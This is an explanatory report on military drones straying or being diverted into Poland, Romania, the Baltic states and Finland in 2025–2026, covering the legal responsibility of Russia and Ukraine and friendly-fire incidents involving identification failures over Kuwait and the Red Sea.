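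Intention still affects how the victim may respond, because force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A single accident is over once the drone has crashed, so bombing its launch site would not repel an attack. Repeated "accidents" that the sender makes no effort to prevent are harder to excuse. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court left open whether the mining of one warship might be enough to count as an armed attack, so the threshold is not impossibly high.

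By these standards, the September incursion was a grave violation of sovereignty but probably not an armed attack. Most of the drones were unarmed, they killed nobody, and a NATO missile did the worst damage to a home. Poland did not need to prove an armed attack to shoot at the drones, because a state may use force against a military drone in its own airspace to defend its borders. The Lublin prosecutors relied on Polish border protection law and the constitution when they cleared the commander and pilots.

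### NATO's Articles 4 and 5

Poland invoked Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty on 10 September. A member may do so if it believes any member's territory, independence or security is threatened. The allies must then consult, but they do not have to use force or agree that an attack has occurred.

Under Article 5, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". A government could meet this duty with air defences, intelligence or troops, and no ally is automatically at war. The article refers to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, so the same uncertainty about what counts as an armed attack applies. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

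The consultations about Poland led to Operation Eastern Sentry, which NATO announced on 12 September 2025. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the incursion was dangerous whether or not it was intentional, so the allies could strengthen their defences without settling the dispute over intent. Denmark offered two F-16s and an air defence frigate, France three Rafale fighters and Germany four Eurofighters.

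The operation has since gained some equipment better suited to slow drones than fast jets are. In June 2026 the Czech Republic sent attack helicopters armed with small guided rockets for use against Shaheds. Helicopters can fly at a drone's speed, which gives the crew more time to look at the drone before firing. In August Slovakia approved sending soldiers and new radars to Poland and Romania.

Poland also made suspicious aircraft easier to pick out by limiting low-level traffic along its borders with Belarus and Ukraine. Until December 2025, it banned civil drones and restricted light aircraft in a strip 26 to 46 km deep and up to 9,500 feet, below most airline traffic. Crewed aircraft could still fly there by day if they had a flight plan, a transponder and two-way radio. An unidentified radar echo in the strip was therefore more likely to be a drone from the war.

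### The apartment block in Galați

Galați is a Romanian city on the Danube, near the Ukrainian port of Reni, which Russia repeatedly attacks. At 1.46 a.m. on 29 May 2026, Romanian forces detected a drone in Ukrainian airspace, 19 km from the border. At about 2 a.m. it hit a ten-storey apartment building in Galați, and the explosion started a fire in a tenth-floor flat.

A Russian drone hit a high-rise building in Romania and caused minor injuries to two people, a woman with first-degree burns and a 14-year-old in shock (Militarnyi, *Russian Drone Hits High-Rise Building in Romania, Injuries Reported*, 2026). About 70 people left the building. Romania had recorded 28 Russian drone breaches of its airspace since Russia began attacking the Danube ports, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), but none had injured anyone before. A month earlier, another drone had damaged an outbuilding in the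 same city.

The Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 112* (2026) identifies this drone as a Geran-2, the Russian-built version of the Shahed, carrying a high-explosive warhead equivalent to about 30 kg of TNT. It navigated using several satellite systems at once. The ministry matched the wreckage to drones from six earlier incidents and listed no camera or other sensor for finding targets. On this evidence, the drone was flying to a position and did not select the building as a target.

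Romanian leaders agreed that Russia was responsible but described the event differently. President Nicușor Dan called it an "assault". Associated Press' *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* (2026) quoted General Gheorghe Maxim, acting commander of the joint staff, as saying it was "not an attack from Russia against Romania". Both descriptions could be legally correct, because Russia had launched an armed drone in an unlawful war and it had injured people in Romania, but no public evidence showed that anyone had aimed it there. The foreign ministry summoned Russia's ambassador and asked NATO to speed up deliveries of anti-drone equipment. Romania could also have requested consultations under Article 4, but no formal NATO meeting took place that day.

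Two F-16s and a helicopter had taken off with permission to engage, but the drone hit the building before anyone shot it down. A law passed in 2025 allows Romanian forces to shoot down drones as a last resort, although they have been cautious near populated areas. At 100 knots, the drone would have taken about six minutes from first detection to reach the border, leaving perhaps eight more before it struck.

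### Cleared to fire, November 2026

Three Russian cruise missiles landed in Poland in November 2026. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) identifies them as Kh-101s and includes a photograph of smoke over the village of Chmielek on 20 November. On 23 November NATO held an emergency meeting and agreed to send an early-warning aircraft. Late that night a Russian drone entered Polish airspace during another attack on western Ukraine.

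The Operational Command put its air defences on alert and gave permission to shoot. Radar tracked the drone throughout. After it turned east, the command decided not to fire because shooting it down could endanger civilians, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026).

The drone's type and the reason it turned are not public. It could have turned at a point on a planned route, on an operator's instruction or in reaction to interference. Two-thirds of the 96 drones that Russia launched against Ukraine that night had jet engines. Defenders have less time to observe a jet-powered drone before deciding whether to act than they have with a propeller-driven Geran.

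### What each choice cost

The missile fired to stop drones over Wyryki-Wola wrecked a house, and the drones may have been carrying nothing. The missile cost several hundred thousand dollars, while the drones probably cost a small fraction of that. Bosacki's presentation then gave Russia a genuine Polish error to point to, even though the incursion was real. The Lublin prosecutors found that the missile strike formally met the definition of an offence that endangers many lives, but decided it was not a crime because the soldiers had acted within their duties. Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that the prosecutors considered the damage an unavoidable consequence of a rapid response.

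General Roman Polko, a retired Polish commander, told Rzeczpospolita that fighters and their missiles were not designed to shoot down drones, and that using them could lead to accidents like the one in Wyryki-Wola. He also argued that a drone that was not shot down might hit an arms factory or a block of flats in Lublin. Almost exactly that happened in Galați eight months after the Polish incursion, though shooting the drone down could also have dropped a live warhead on the city.

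Poland's decision to hold fire in November had no visible consequence except that another Russian violation went unpunished. But the Polish commander had a continuous radar track of a drone that was already leaving, while Romania's pilots had a few minutes in the dark to respond to an armed drone approaching a city.

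## Ukrainian drones diverted into the Baltic states and Finland, 2026

In 2026, armed drones that Ukraine had launched at Russia entered Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, all of which support Ukraine. The drones that crossed into Poland and Romania, by contrast, came from Russia. Most of the Ukrainian drones crashed in open country or flew out again, and the authorities reported no deaths, but one hit an oil depot and triggered the collapse of Latvia's government.

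Ukraine's main targets in the area were Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Russia's Baltic ports handle nearly 40 per cent of the country's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). Ukraine attacked Ust-Luga five times in the last ten days of March. Drones flying there from Ukraine pass close to Latvia and Estonia, and one that misses Primorsk may carry on into Finland.

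### From Lake Lavysas to Rēzekne

On 23 March a drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania, probably after going off course during an attack on Primorsk. Two days later another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, 2 km from the Russian border, and a third came down in the Krāslava district of Latvia. Nobody was hurt at Auvere and the station kept running.

Such incidents were rare before 2026. OSW's *Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from a Warsaw research centre, dates the first Ukrainian drone in Estonia to August 2025. Earlier stray drones were mostly Russian, including a Shahed that crashed in Latvia in September 2024. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts nine incidents in the three countries in all of 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May.

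Two drones fell near Kouvola in southeastern Finland on 29 March. One still carried its warhead, which Finnish authorities destroyed in a controlled explosion. The Finnish air force identified one drone from that day as an AN-196, a Ukrainian long-range one-way attack drone. Ukraine apologised, said it had sent no drones towards Finland, and blamed Russian electronic interference. The four governments announced no evidence that any of these drones had selected its own target. The incidents are consistent with weapons flying set routes to fixed coordinates.

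On 7 May three drones entered Latvia from Russia. One exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 km from the border, damaging four empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed elsewhere in Latvia, and the third flew out again. *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* (Potapkin, 2026) cites local reports that the alert reached people in Rēzekne only when they could already see and hear the drones. Kyiv acknowledged three days later that the drones were Ukrainian. Potapkin writes that many Latvians saw the delay as reluctance to admit that a friendly country's weapons could endanger them.

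Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, announced his resignation on 10 May. He said he wanted to keep the armed forces out of a political campaign, while Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said she had asked him to resign. His party then left the coalition, and Siliņa, who no longer had a majority, resigned too. The coalition had been weak before the drones arrived. Its parties were arguing over a loan to the national airline, and in April a parliamentary vote to remove Sprūds had failed by 43 to 50. The drones injured no one, but they led to the fall of a government that might well have fallen over another issue.

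### How a drone loses its way

A drone on a set route uses satellite signals to calculate its position, and its autopilot corrects course when that position is off the route. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the drone, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them.

When jamming leaves the receiver without a position, the drone has to estimate its location from its last known position, heading and speed, a method called dead reckoning. Small mistakes add up because the drone has nothing to check them against. If its heading is wrong by 5 degrees, it will be about 9 km off course after 100 km and 26 km after 300 km. Wind can add to the error. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 32 minutes to cover 100 km, and in that time a 20 km/h crosswind that it cannot measure pushes it another 11 km sideways.

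An error of 9 km is more than enough to explain a drone 2 km inside Estonia. The drone at Rēzekne, 40 km inside Latvia, is harder to explain this way. Even if it had been flying exactly along the border, a steady 5-degree error would have taken about 460 km to carry it that far into the country. A larger error, a strong wind or a false position is more likely.

Spoofing gives a drone a false position. If a drone is flying north along its planned route and false signals place it 10 km east of its true position, the autopilot turns west to correct the apparent error. The drone ends up flying 10 km west of its route while its navigation system shows it on course. Latvia and Estonia lie to the west of the route to Ust-Luga. When the drone picks up genuine signals again outside the spoofed area, it may turn back towards its planned route, which could explain why some drones crossed the border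 and then left.

A defender can protect a port by broadcasting false signals over a wide area, without knowing where any particular drone is. Sending a drone to a chosen place is much harder, because the operator has to track the drone's real position and keep adjusting the false one as it moves. Jamming cannot steer a drone to a chosen place, but Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, a legal analysis, accepts that spoofers can sometimes do so.

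### Did Russia send the drones there on purpose?

Russia routinely jams and spoofs satellite navigation to protect itself from Ukrainian drones. Estonia's military reported heavy jamming and spoofing when a drone entered the country on 19 May (Hallam, 2026, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*). Latvia said it had identified Russian electronic warfare before another drone crossed its border on 8 June. Several of the incidents also coincided with Ukrainian attacks on the Baltic ports. Interference is therefore the most likely cause of most of the diversions, but its presence in the area does not prove that it misled each drone, because navigation equipment can also fail on its own.

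Ukraine accuses Russia of deliberately steering the drones into NATO countries. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 10 May that investigations had proved this for the Rēzekne drones. The ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, later told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence to support the accusation. But a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation was still trying to determine how Russia was diverting the drones. Newswav's *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also called the diversions deliberate. An adviser to the Lithuanian president said only that this was possible.

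The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers claims that Russia systematically takes over and redirects Ukrainian drones "likely exaggerated". It finds navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible in most cases. Most of the drones hit nothing of value, which supports this view. The large number that went west is weaker evidence of steering than it seems, because drones that drift east come down in Russia, where foreign investigators cannot count them.

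The incidents embarrassed Ukraine's supporters and brought down one of their governments, so Russia had a motive to send drones across the border, or at least little reason to be careful. That does not show that anyone sent them deliberately. On the public evidence, Russia probably diverted many of the drones without choosing where they went.

Ukraine's choice of route may also have contributed. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine flew its drones along the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this and said it chose routes that minimised the danger to its allies. If the Swedish source is right, the drones were flying where even a small error would take them into a NATO country.

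Just Security also considers whether artificial intelligence played a part at Rēzekne. Some Ukrainian drones can recognise targets in camera images, and some commentators have suggested that one of them lost its navigation signals and mistook the Latvian oil depot for a Russian one. The only evidence offered for this theory is that a lost drone from a campaign against oil facilities hit an oil depot. That is a striking coincidence, but a drone flying to false coordinates could also have hit the depot by chance. The Latvian authorities did not report finding a target-recognition system in the wreckage.

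### Latvia's rule on when to fire

French fighters from NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission patrolled Latvia's eastern border for several hours on 7 May without shooting anything down. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026), they could engage a target only after identifying it visually, and only if there was "absolute certainty" that doing so would not endanger civilians.

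The requirement for visual identification protects people in other aircraft, such as a private plane with a broken radio, but identification takes time. Radar operators must notice the drone and guide a fighter to it, and the pilot must then find it. At 100 knots, a drone covers the 40 km from the border to Rēzekne in 13 minutes. Latvia issued its first alert that day at 4.09 a.m., when there was little or no daylight to see by.

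Absolute certainty about civilian safety is even harder to achieve, as the stray missile at Wyryki-Wola showed. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost any shot over inhabited land. Yet a drone that a pilot does not shoot down may go on to hit a building, as one did in Galați three weeks later. Estonia described a more practical standard when it had a drone shot down on 19 May, saying it had tried to minimise the effect on civilians and infrastructure.

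The rule about firing explains only part of what went wrong on 7 May, because it could not apply to a drone that nobody had detected. Officials said at first that the military had held fire for safety reasons, but the commander of the armed forces, Kaspars Pudāns, later admitted that the drones had arrived at different times and that sensors had missed the first one, as Potapkin recounts.

Lithuanian radar also missed a drone that crashed in the Utena district on 17 May, and local residents reported the wreck. The defence minister took nearly a week to confirm that it was Ukrainian, according to LRT (2026), Lithuania's public broadcaster. On 23 May another drone exploded when it fell into Lake Drīdzis in Latvia. The armed forces had not seen it arrive, so they sent no warning to people's phones.

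### Shootdowns and misses

A NATO fighter shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May. The Estonian military was already tracking the drone in Russia when it crossed the border at about noon. A Romanian F-16 that was already in the air on a training flight destroyed it with a single missile at 12.14 p.m., and the wreckage fell in a field near the village of Kablaküla. NATO told Reuters that the Baltic mission, which had patrolled the region since 2004, had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance.

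The next day, a drone triggered an air alert in Vilnius, and Lithuania's political leaders went to shelters. Portuguese F-16s flew in from Estonia and Lithuanian helicopters joined the search, but bad weather grounded the Romanian fighters at Šiauliai, in northern Lithuania. The drone disappeared from radar before anyone could intercept it.

Shortly after 10 a.m. on 8 June, a French Rafale shot down a drone near Berzgale, a Latvian village about 30 km from the Russian border. People in the area had already been told to stay indoors. Latvia's new defence minister, Raivis Melnis, said NATO's command had made the final decision to fire (Sytas and Laizans, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*, 2026). The missile and the wreckage caused no damage. In *Allied fighters shoot down foreign drone in Latvian airspace* (2026), the Latvian Ministry of Defence blamed Russian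 electromagnetic warfare for the drone's arrival but did not say who had launched it.

Fighters can shoot down drones at night, although the other two successful interceptions took place in daylight over thinly populated country. Italian fighters brought down a drone near Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city, shortly after midnight on 15 September. It was the first drone shot down over Lithuania, according to Meduza's *NATO fighter jets shoot down drone over Lithuania for the first time* (2026). The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) reported that it had probably come from Belarus but that its origin was still unknown. Infrared cameras can help pilots see a drone at night, though the picture may not show who launched it or whether it is armed.

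On 11 November NATO fighters failed to shoot down another drone over Lithuania. Operators detected it at about 1.20 a.m., after watching three others on the Belarusian side of the border. It flew into southern Lithuania, briefly crossed into Poland, then returned and flew north for more than 200 km before leaving for Latvia. The pilots identified it near Kaunas but held fire because it was over a built-up area, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). They later tried twice to shoot it down, and at least one missile missed.

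The missile came down in the northern district of Biržai. Daily Baltic's *Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district* (2026) reported that police anti-terrorist officers, forensic experts and soldiers went to the village of Eiminiškės to deal with it. Waiting to fire until the drone had left Kaunas moved the danger from a city to a village. About ten reports of weather balloons added to the confusion that night and led to restrictions on airport landings, which disrupted some 470 passengers' journeys.

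A Lithuanian military official thought the drone might have strayed from a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night, but its type was unknown. It had passed through the airspace of at least three countries, and the pilots who saw it could not say whose it was. After another drone briefly entered Latvia later in November, the country's army declined to say where it had come from and warned that more were likely, according to Euronews' *NATO jets scrambled after drone briefly enters Latvian airspace* (2026).

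### Does Ukraine answer for a diverted drone?

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they make mistakes.

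Ukraine's armed forces launched the drones, which entered Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland without permission. A state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to, so Ukraine appears to have broken its obligations to these countries unless it has a valid excuse. Its right to defend itself against Russia justifies striking a Russian port but is not enough to excuse the incursions, because the Articles leave open how far self-defence can excuse harm to a third country.

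Ukraine's best argument is force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that blows a state aircraft into another country. False satellite signals can have much the same effect on a drone. Once the drone is off course and out of contact, Ukraine cannot keep it out of Latvia.

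A state cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. Under the commentary's fairly generous reading of the first limit, a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still have an excuse. That would help Ukraine with the first incidents. By May, however, it knew that drones on these routes were ending up in friendly countries. It could also have kept them further from the border, so it is hard to argue that avoiding Latvia was impossible. If Ukraine was using the border as a shield, as the Swedish source claimed, it had accepted the risk and cannot rely on force majeure.

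Distress, another traditional excuse, allows a pilot to enter foreign airspace to save lives, for example in an emergency landing, but it does not fit a drone with nobody on board. Even if an excuse succeeded, Ukraine might still owe compensation for material loss, because the Articles leave that question open.

The Baltic governments have directed their protests at Russia, but they have also asked Ukraine to take more care. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, wanted Ukraine to keep its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", and Poland's defence minister urged it to be very precise about their routes, according to *Latvia scrambles NATO jets in latest Baltic drone alert* (Hallam, 2026). Pevkur told the Kyiv Independent that there was no need to put Estonians' support for Ukraine at risk. Ukraine apologised to Estonia and offered to send experts to help protect Baltic airspace.

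### What Russia would owe

Russia can be responsible for the same incident, even though the drone was not Russian. Its armed forces almost certainly carried out the jamming and spoofing, so their conduct is attributable to the Russian state. Just Security argues that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty, whether or not it meant to, because its interference sent the drones across the border. It overstates the case by calling this conclusion irrefutable. Someone would still have to show that interference caused a particular drone to stray, and courts have rarely had to decide whether a state violates another's airspace by misdirecting a third country's aircraft.

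Russia would have trouble finding a legal excuse. It cannot claim force majeure because it caused the interference itself. Necessity covers a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave danger, but Russia helped create the danger by invading Ukraine. It also cannot claim self-defence against Ukrainian attacks that are themselves lawful self-defence.

If Russia is responsible, it must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation. For Rēzekne, Russia would have to pay for the damaged tanks and other losses that the interference caused, and probably acknowledge the violation or apologise. Latvia could also press Russia to comply by taking countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would otherwise be unlawful. Latvia could hold Ukraine responsible for Ukraine's part, but it could not collect more than its total loss from the two states combined.

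Intent matters more to the serious accusations. Just Security argues that a genuine accident would not break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, because the force must be directed "against" a state. But it says Russia could still be in breach if it knew, or should have known, that its interference was likely to send armed drones over the border and took no precautions. The incidents in March gave Russia ample warning. Even then, the analysis concludes, the damage probably fell short of an armed attack. But if Russia deliberately diverted a drone to cause harm in Latvia, that could begin an armed conflict between the two countries in the legal sense.

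The law of neutrality, which protects countries outside a war, depends less on intent. States at war may not enter neutral territory or carry out hostile acts there. When the effects of lawful fighting spill over the border, lawyers weigh the fighting state's military needs against the neutral country's right to be left alone. Just Security argues that foreseeable damage in the Baltic states should count as a violation, but calls it a close case. Russia has a real interest in protecting its ports, and it is unclear whether it could have done so with less interference near the border.

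### The duty not to lend airspace

Russia accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace. On 31 March Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia would respond if they did. In May Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ukraine was planning to launch drones from Latvia and its neighbours, and threatened retaliation. Russia's foreign intelligence service said Latvia had agreed to the plan.

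Latvia's envoy called the ambassador's claims "pure fiction". The three Baltic foreign ministers had already said in April that their countries had never allowed attacks on Russia from their territory or airspace (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint statement by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The Nordic countries joined them in rejecting the accusations (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the Nordic-Baltic countries*, 2026). Ukraine said it had never asked to use Baltic airspace. When a Russian deputy foreign minister repeated the accusation in July, Baltic diplomats protested together in Moscow (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

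A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. But the Court also said that controlling a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there. If Lithuanian radar never detected a drone, the drone's presence is therefore weak evidence that Lithuania allowed its flight.

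Neutral states have a more specific duty to keep the aircraft of countries at war out of their airspace. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which experts drafted in 1923 but governments never adopted as a treaty, require a neutral government to use "the means at its disposal" to prevent entry. A state can meet this duty without stopping every drone, but a government that knowingly leaves gaps in its defences may find it harder to say that it tried. Another Just Security analysis lists neutrality, along with law enforcement and self-defence, as a possible legal basis for using force against intruding drones.

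Permitting Ukrainian flights would not necessarily have made the Baltic states accomplices in a crime against Russia, because Ukraine is defending itself and the UN Charter allows other countries to help. But letting armed drones through on their way to Russian ports would be difficult to reconcile with neutrality, and it would strengthen Russia's argument for treating the Baltic states as participants in the war. The Baltic governments' denials that they gave permission therefore matter, and their conduct supports those denials. They raised alerts, sent up fighters and had several suspected Ukrainian drones shot down, which they would be unlikely to do if they had secretly agreed to let the drones pass.

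## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

Latvia requires pilots to see a target before firing, to protect friendly aircraft. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters in daylight, and whoever fired may have been close enough to see them. Lawyers and military planners call such a mistake an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects the commander did not mean to attack.

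### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three U.S. F-15 fighters in Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) by U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely.

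Kuwait had reason to be nervous on the third day of the war with Iran. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before. According to Dawn's *Kuwait shoots down US jets in friendly-fire incident, US Centcom says* (2026), Kuwait had already intercepted drones near two residential districts that morning. None of the accounts suggests that the Iranian drones selected their own targets, and all three aircraft that Kuwait hit by mistake had crews.

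Neither government said whether a missile battery or a fighter had fired, and "air defences" can mean either. Early suspicion fell on a Patriot, an American-made ground-based missile system that Kuwait operates. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets (TWZ, 2026). People familiar with the case also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

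The damage supports the fighter account. One F-15E spun to the ground with both tail fins missing, and a former Air Force pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested shots from behind with a small heat-seeking missile. A ground-launched missile, with its larger warhead, would probably have done more damage. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video showing an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E in the same frame. Nobody has publicly authenticated the video, though Newdick thinks it is genuine.

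Not everyone accepts that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down the aircraft. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames air defence operators working from a cluttered radar picture, which seems to describe a ground battery rather than a fighter. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still called the single-fighter account uncorroborated in June. The anonymous sources may all have been repeating the same early report. A Kuwaiti fighter is still the more likely explanation, mainly because of the damage to the aircraft.

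Iranian state media first reported that Iranian forces had hit an American plane, but in June three men with their faces hidden gave a different account on state television. They said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in northern Kuwait, from two F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti pilot to fire on the Americans. Such a raid would explain why the pilot expected hostile jets, but not the mistake at close range, because an F-5 is much smaller than an F-15E and has one tail fin instead of two. Newdick suggests that the pilot may have mistaken the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s, which also have two tail fins.

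Both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026). Neither has published its findings. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which the Congressional Research Service updated on 5 October, still cited only CENTCOM's report from March.

### The suggestion that AI was to blame

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to artificial intelligence. The article appeared during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. It argued that a Patriot's software should recognise American jets, so either the software or the crew might have failed.

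The article identified no AI system in use in Kuwait that morning, and no witness, document or official who blamed one. It also treated a Patriot as the probable cause, but later evidence points more towards a piloted fighter. The magazine acknowledged that the cause might never be known. Software could still have contributed, for example by giving a pilot or controller the wrong label for the American formation, but so far that is a guess.

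### How identification friend or foe works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems should have protected the American F-15Es, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was unclear whether the jets had them switched on.

An interrogator on a fighter, ship or missile battery sends a coded signal at 1,030 megahertz. An aircraft's transponder checks that the signal is valid and replies at 1,090 megahertz. The exchange takes a fraction of a second. The interrogator calculates the aircraft's distance from the delay and its direction from where the antenna was pointing, and a computer attaches the reply to the radar track at that position. Civil transponders use the same frequencies but reply to any interrogator. Military modes encrypt the signal and the reply with keys that the armed forces change regularly, so that an enemy cannot trigger a transponder or copy its reply.

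A friendly aircraft can go unidentified for many reasons. Its crew may have switched the transponder off to hide from the enemy and forgotten to switch it on again. Its key may be out of date, or its clock may be wrong, and the current encrypted mode depends on accurate time. In a steep turn, the airframe can block the antenna. The interrogator may also be broken or have the wrong keys. Allies also have to get the same keys to each other's units. In crowded airspace, replies can overlap, or the computer can attach a good reply to the wrong track.

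An operator sees much the same thing in all these cases, a radar track with no friendly label. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine said that crews should then go and look at the aircraft. Having its transponder off does not by itself make a jet a lawful target, the pilot said, because the jet must also show some hostile intent.

### How often a silent aircraft is friendly

The probability that an aircraft is hostile if it fails to reply depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are in the air. If 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply and hostile aircraft never reply, then with *F* friendly and *H* hostile aircraft, the share of silent aircraft that are friendly is 0.02*F* ÷ (0.02*F* + *H*).

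If identification equipment fails on 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, and hostile aircraft are always silent, the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. With 20 friendly and 2 hostile aircraft, an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft will be silent, so a silent aircraft is friendly about 17 per cent of the time (0.4 in 2.4). With 200 friendly aircraft and the same 2 hostile ones, an average of 4 friendly aircraft will be silent, and the figure rises to about 67 per cent (4 in 6). A crew that had learned on quiet days to treat silent aircraft as hostile would be wrong about two-thirds of them on a busy day.

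The 2 per cent failure rate is illustrative, and a real crew can also check an aircraft's speed, height and direction, or query it again. If each failure were independent, a second query would cut the expected number of friendly aircraft that fail to reply from 4 to 0.08, and only about 4 per cent of the aircraft that failed to reply twice would be friendly. But a transponder with the wrong key will fail every time, so a second query would make the crew more confident that the aircraft was hostile without giving it any new information.

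The same problem makes it unlikely that three separate failures caused the losses over Kuwait. If each F-15E had an independent 2 per cent chance of not replying, all three would fail to reply together only once in 125,000 flights. A single fault that affected the whole formation even once in 1,000 flights would be 125 times as likely. That fault might have been a wrong key in all three jets, a broken interrogator in the Kuwaiti fighter, or a ground controller telling the pilot that the formation was hostile.

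A former F/A-18 pilot made the same point to Newdick about accidental missile launches: "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" The former pilot thought a controller might have talked the Kuwaiti pilot into seeing what he expected, though even that seemed barely plausible. Newdick also mentions speculation that the Kuwaiti pilot deliberately fired on an ally. Intent would also be a shared cause, but there is no public evidence of a motive or an order.

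### One false picture on the USS Gettysburg

The US Navy has documented a case in which a ship's faulty picture of the airspace endangered several aircraft. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other by about 100 feet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

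The ships had been fighting off missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. A data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening. Commanders had also reassigned strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg. By the time the jets came back, people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

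Several other problems coincided, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The watch was changing in the cruiser's combat centre, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The ship's IFF and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead were both faulty. The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

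The identification friend or foe (IFF) system on USS Gettysburg had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) lists out-of-date replies on the display, missing encrypted replies, and replies that the computer did not match to the shared radar picture. It also cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Sailors on watch did not know which functions were working, so when they saw no reply, they could not tell whether the aircraft had failed to send one or their own equipment was faulty.

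One of the pilots saw the missile rise and at first thought the ship was shooting at a drone the jets had also been looking for. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer monitoring the battle for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire.

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In its public summary, the U.S. Navy also blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and the failure of the captain's team to challenge him forcefully. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

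### The Patriots of 2003

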